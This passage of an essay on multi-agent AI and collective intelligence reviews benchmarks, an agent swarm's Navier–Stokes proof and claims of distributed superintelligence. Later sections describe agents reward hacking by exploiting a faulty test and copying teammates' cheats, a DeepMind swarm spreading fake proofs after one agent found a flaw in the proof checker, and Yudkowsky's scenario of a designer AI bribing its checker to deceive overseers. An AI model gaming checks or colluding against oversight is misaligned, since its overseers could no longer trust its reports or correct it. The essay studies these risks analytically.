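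Training experiments give the idea better support. When the researchers rewarded a small model only for correct answers and proper formatting, it asked itself questions and disagreed with itself more often. They also trained some models on dialogues and others on monologues before the main training, using the same problems and correct answers. After 40 steps of the main training, the dialogue version of one model got about 38% of problems right and the monologue version 28%. For a second model, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. But the first model eventually matched its dialogue version without either kind of preliminary training, so dialogue seems to have helped that model, at least, learn faster but not reach a higher level.

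Kim, Lai and colleagues don't say whether the working is a conversation among simulated people or one mind imagining such a conversation. A comment on the forum post *AGIs as collectives* suggests two ways to tell several AIs from one. The first is to ask whether they have different ultimate goals, so that each has to guess what the others will do. The second is to ask whether two sets of computers would both keep pursuing goals if someone cut every cable between them. The voices in a chain of working pass neither test, because one network writes all of them and training rewards them together for one answer.

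Evans and colleagues treat these inner debates as a sign that intelligence is social. But the result fits a single mind at least as well, because if one model can get the benefits of an argument by arguing with itself, it has less need of other minds.

### When does a team of agents beat one agent?

Separate agents can still work at the same time, remember different things and check each other's work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured whether these advantages outweigh the extra work of coordinating the agents. The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and task, and gave each system the same tools and a similar amount of computation. It counted a model that reflects on its own work as one agent, so Kim, Lai and colleagues' societies would be single agents too.

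The results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63.1% and a single agent 34.9%, because team members could look into different sources at once. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, a single agent scored 56.8% and every kind of team did worse. A team whose members didn't communicate scored 17%. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and built it. A team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although neither job needed doing separately, and only the third agent did anything useful.

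This is much the same pattern as in human groups, which gain when they can divide the work and lose when each step depends on the one before. The worst teams also had no way to correct mistakes, because they joined their members' answers without a vote, which would have let errors cancel out as they do in Condorcet's formula.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of a task. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers, they compared one agent with a team of three: one to talk to the customer, one to use the database and one to advise on company policy. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 comparisons that met their basic checks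 and tied in the other. In two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team did worse by 13 and 22 percentage points. Without a resource limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and used 5.5 times as much text to do so.

The team's bad design caused part of that failure. The member that planned the work never saw the exact description of the database tools, and about three-quarters of its orders to change a record weren't carried out exactly as written. The Mars Climate Orbiter had a similar problem, since its teams each did their own part but connected the parts wrongly. A better-designed team might do better, but a single agent doesn't have this problem.

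One agent can also imitate a team by calling on a library of specialised instructions, or skills. According to *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), this gives similar results with far less text, until the library holds too many skills that are easy to confuse. Sorting the skills into a hierarchy then helps. So some of the apparent benefit of having several minds comes from good organisation, which a single mind can also have.

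### Ten thousand agents and one proof

These experiments used small teams, mostly of models much weaker than the best of 2026. A much larger group of AI agents has since solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the agents proved that it can when a smooth force acts on the fluid.

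OpenAI's staff divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to collect the best ideas, and passed these between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

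Keeping the groups apart and then sharing their best ideas resembles what worked in Derex and Boyd's experiment, where people who saw only part of each other's work explored more alternatives. The agents on this problem sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or pieces of words. That is roughly 48,000 tokens per message, about half a novel, so the agents did a lot of work between messages. Willison, a programmer and blogger, estimates that the wider effort's 300 billion tokens would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which would put the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million.

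The solution of a Millennium Prize problem by OpenAI's agents is the strongest example so far of machine collective intelligence. The agents shared a goal and worked at machine speed, whereas the algebraists who classified the finite simple groups needed about half a century and had no central office to set their goal. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, so people still supplied the goal and some of the strategy.

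It is harder to tell how much the group itself contributed, because the agents ran on a new model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also does not describe testing one agent, or 10,000 unconnected ones, with the same budget. Perhaps a hundred agents would have been enough, as they were for the Euler problem.

The agents also started from other people's mathematics. OpenAI began the effort after hearing a rumour it later connected with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had followed a line of research it learned about from their work. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from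 the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. In November, as the mathematician Terence Tao reported, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of a harder version with no outside force, made with a great deal of help from AI. Two people working with AI also fit Evans and colleagues' forecast, and their success suggests that such a result doesn't require thousands of coordinated agents.

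### Is a distributed superintelligence already here?

OpenAI assembled its agents deliberately. *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier*, an October 2026 perspective from the American research institute RAND, argues more broadly that a distributed superintelligence already exists among the millions of models and agents in use worldwide. Its reason is that together they can do things no single model can. It attributes their power more to the speed, low running costs, ease of copying and extraordinary memory of machines than to unusual intelligence.

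RAND's summary of the argument offers these features as reasons but gives no measurement of what the whole collection can do. The argument repeats the institutional claim with machines in place of companies, and like Weyl's version it sets a low bar for superintelligence. A million chatbots answering separate questions do an enormous amount of work, but they don't combine it to solve any larger problem.

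Better evidence would be a case where deployed agents solved a hard problem together without anyone organising them. Agents do sometimes coordinate unprompted. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes 18,000 posts on a German message board by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and used the board to communicate during a web search task. But that task was far from requiring superintelligence.

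RAND advises governments to pay attention to the models that anyone can download and run, as well as to the leading companies. Millions of moderately capable agents could do plenty of harm even if they never formed a single great intellect.

### How cheating spreads through a group

Connecting many minds can also spread their mistakes. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), the network scientist Petter Holme replies to Evans and colleagues that human groups can be collectively stupid as well as collectively intelligent. He suggests that the two may now cancel out, as diminishing returns in science might indicate, and that AI trained on human knowledge could reach the same limit. The Navier–Stokes proof counts against that, since the agents got past a point where people had been stuck for decades. But Holme's broader advice to study the agents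 themselves instead of arguing from human society is sensible.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the marking. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

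In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, which marked code as "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of team members cheated, even though the record was still empty and gave them no bad example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated with that sentence in their instructions, compared with only 4 of 68 team members without it.

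Cheats continued to spread even when they were caught. Vaid added an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record copied it, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. Agents probably treat an "accepted" label as permission, which would explain why they copied accepted cheats far more often than rejected ones. But even a rejected cheat shows them a method that works where honest code always fails, which is probably why some agents copied it anyway.

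Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12%. But the cheating didn't always last, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem in the networks.

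These conditions were artificial, since every task was a programming problem with one faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Something similar has happened with less prompting. According to the technology site tbreak, Davide Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and within 27 minutes fake solutions to the remaining problems had spread through the agents' shared library. Other agents examined the fakes, warned their peers and refused to take part.

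This gives Evans and colleagues some support. The same model behaved very differently under different rules, so companies can't make a group safe just by testing its members one at a time. Warnings from other agents helped a great deal, especially before the record showed an accepted cheat. But the trouble began with an institution, a marking system whose rules rewarded the wrong thing. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Training individual models well still seems to matter, whatever the rules.

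### Would many AIs keep each other honest?

Copies of one model tend to share mistakes, so they may be poor at checking each other. If three AI auditors each missed 10% of violations independently, all three would miss the same violation only 0.1% of the time. But if they shared a blind spot that hid 8% of violations, all three would miss at least 8%.

Evans and colleagues partly anticipate this, since they want governments to have AI systems with distinct values, such as fairness and openness. But an AI auditor with different values from the system it checks can still have the same blind spots, especially if the government and the company buy their AI from the same supplier. Evans and colleagues also say that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill a role. In human courts, identity still matters. A judge can't hear a relative's case, and nobody would trust a trial in which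 the judge, both lawyers and the jury were copies of one person.

Several AIs might also cooperate against the people they work for. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave like a single agent, so people can't stay safe by setting AIs against each other. For example, if one AI designs machines, another checks the designs, and both secretly want something people don't, the designer could offer the checker a share of the gains. Both would then do better by cooperating than by reporting each other. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences could trust such a deal because they could examine each other's code.

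Today's agents are far from this, as the muddled teams in Minecraft show. But agents can act together without agreeing to. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that bad behaviour could appear in many copies of a model at once, and that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. Agents may also be more loyal to their group than employees are to a company. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents in one incident began to risk their own success to help the rest. An agent may also have less reason than a manager to refuse an illegal order, because it may face no penalty comparable to prison.

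Evans and colleagues would probably reply that their institutions should prevent a collective from acting as one. They say that no single concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself, and they want conflict and oversight built into the rules. That may be good advice, but it weakens the forecast, because if people have to work to keep AI plural, the history of intelligence doesn't guarantee that it will be.

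Fears of a single superintelligence would still be relevant if an intelligence explosion produced many minds. Ten thousand agents with one harmful goal could be as dangerous as a single mind with that goal, and harder to shut down if they ran in many places. Evans and colleagues worry that those fears lead to policies against a technology that may never exist, but governments would want to test and monitor AI whether it was one mind or many.

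### Where do people come in?

Evans and colleagues insist that people will keep filling some of the roles in these institutions alongside AI, but their own example suggests how hard that may be. They say America's financial regulator needs AI because business graduates with spreadsheets would be useless against trading firms that use it. The same reasoning could justify replacing people in one job after another, until the remaining human roles were mostly ceremonial. This would be a route to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

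Speed makes AI agents harder to oversee. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the risks of advanced AI, notes that present institutions assume oversight at human speed. It expects some to become mixtures of people and AI, and others to consist only of agents, where agents are faster or cheaper. A person who read one of the Navier–Stokes agents' messages every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need more than ten months to read them all. OpenAI's staff guided the work partly through summaries that another AI wrote. People can direct an organisation this way, as company directors do, but they depend on the summaries being honest and on someone paying attention when an agent reports a problem. In the DeepMind experiment, the honest agents filed complaints about the cheating, but skybrian notes in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*,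 a discussion on the forum Tildes, that nobody was monitoring the complaint box.
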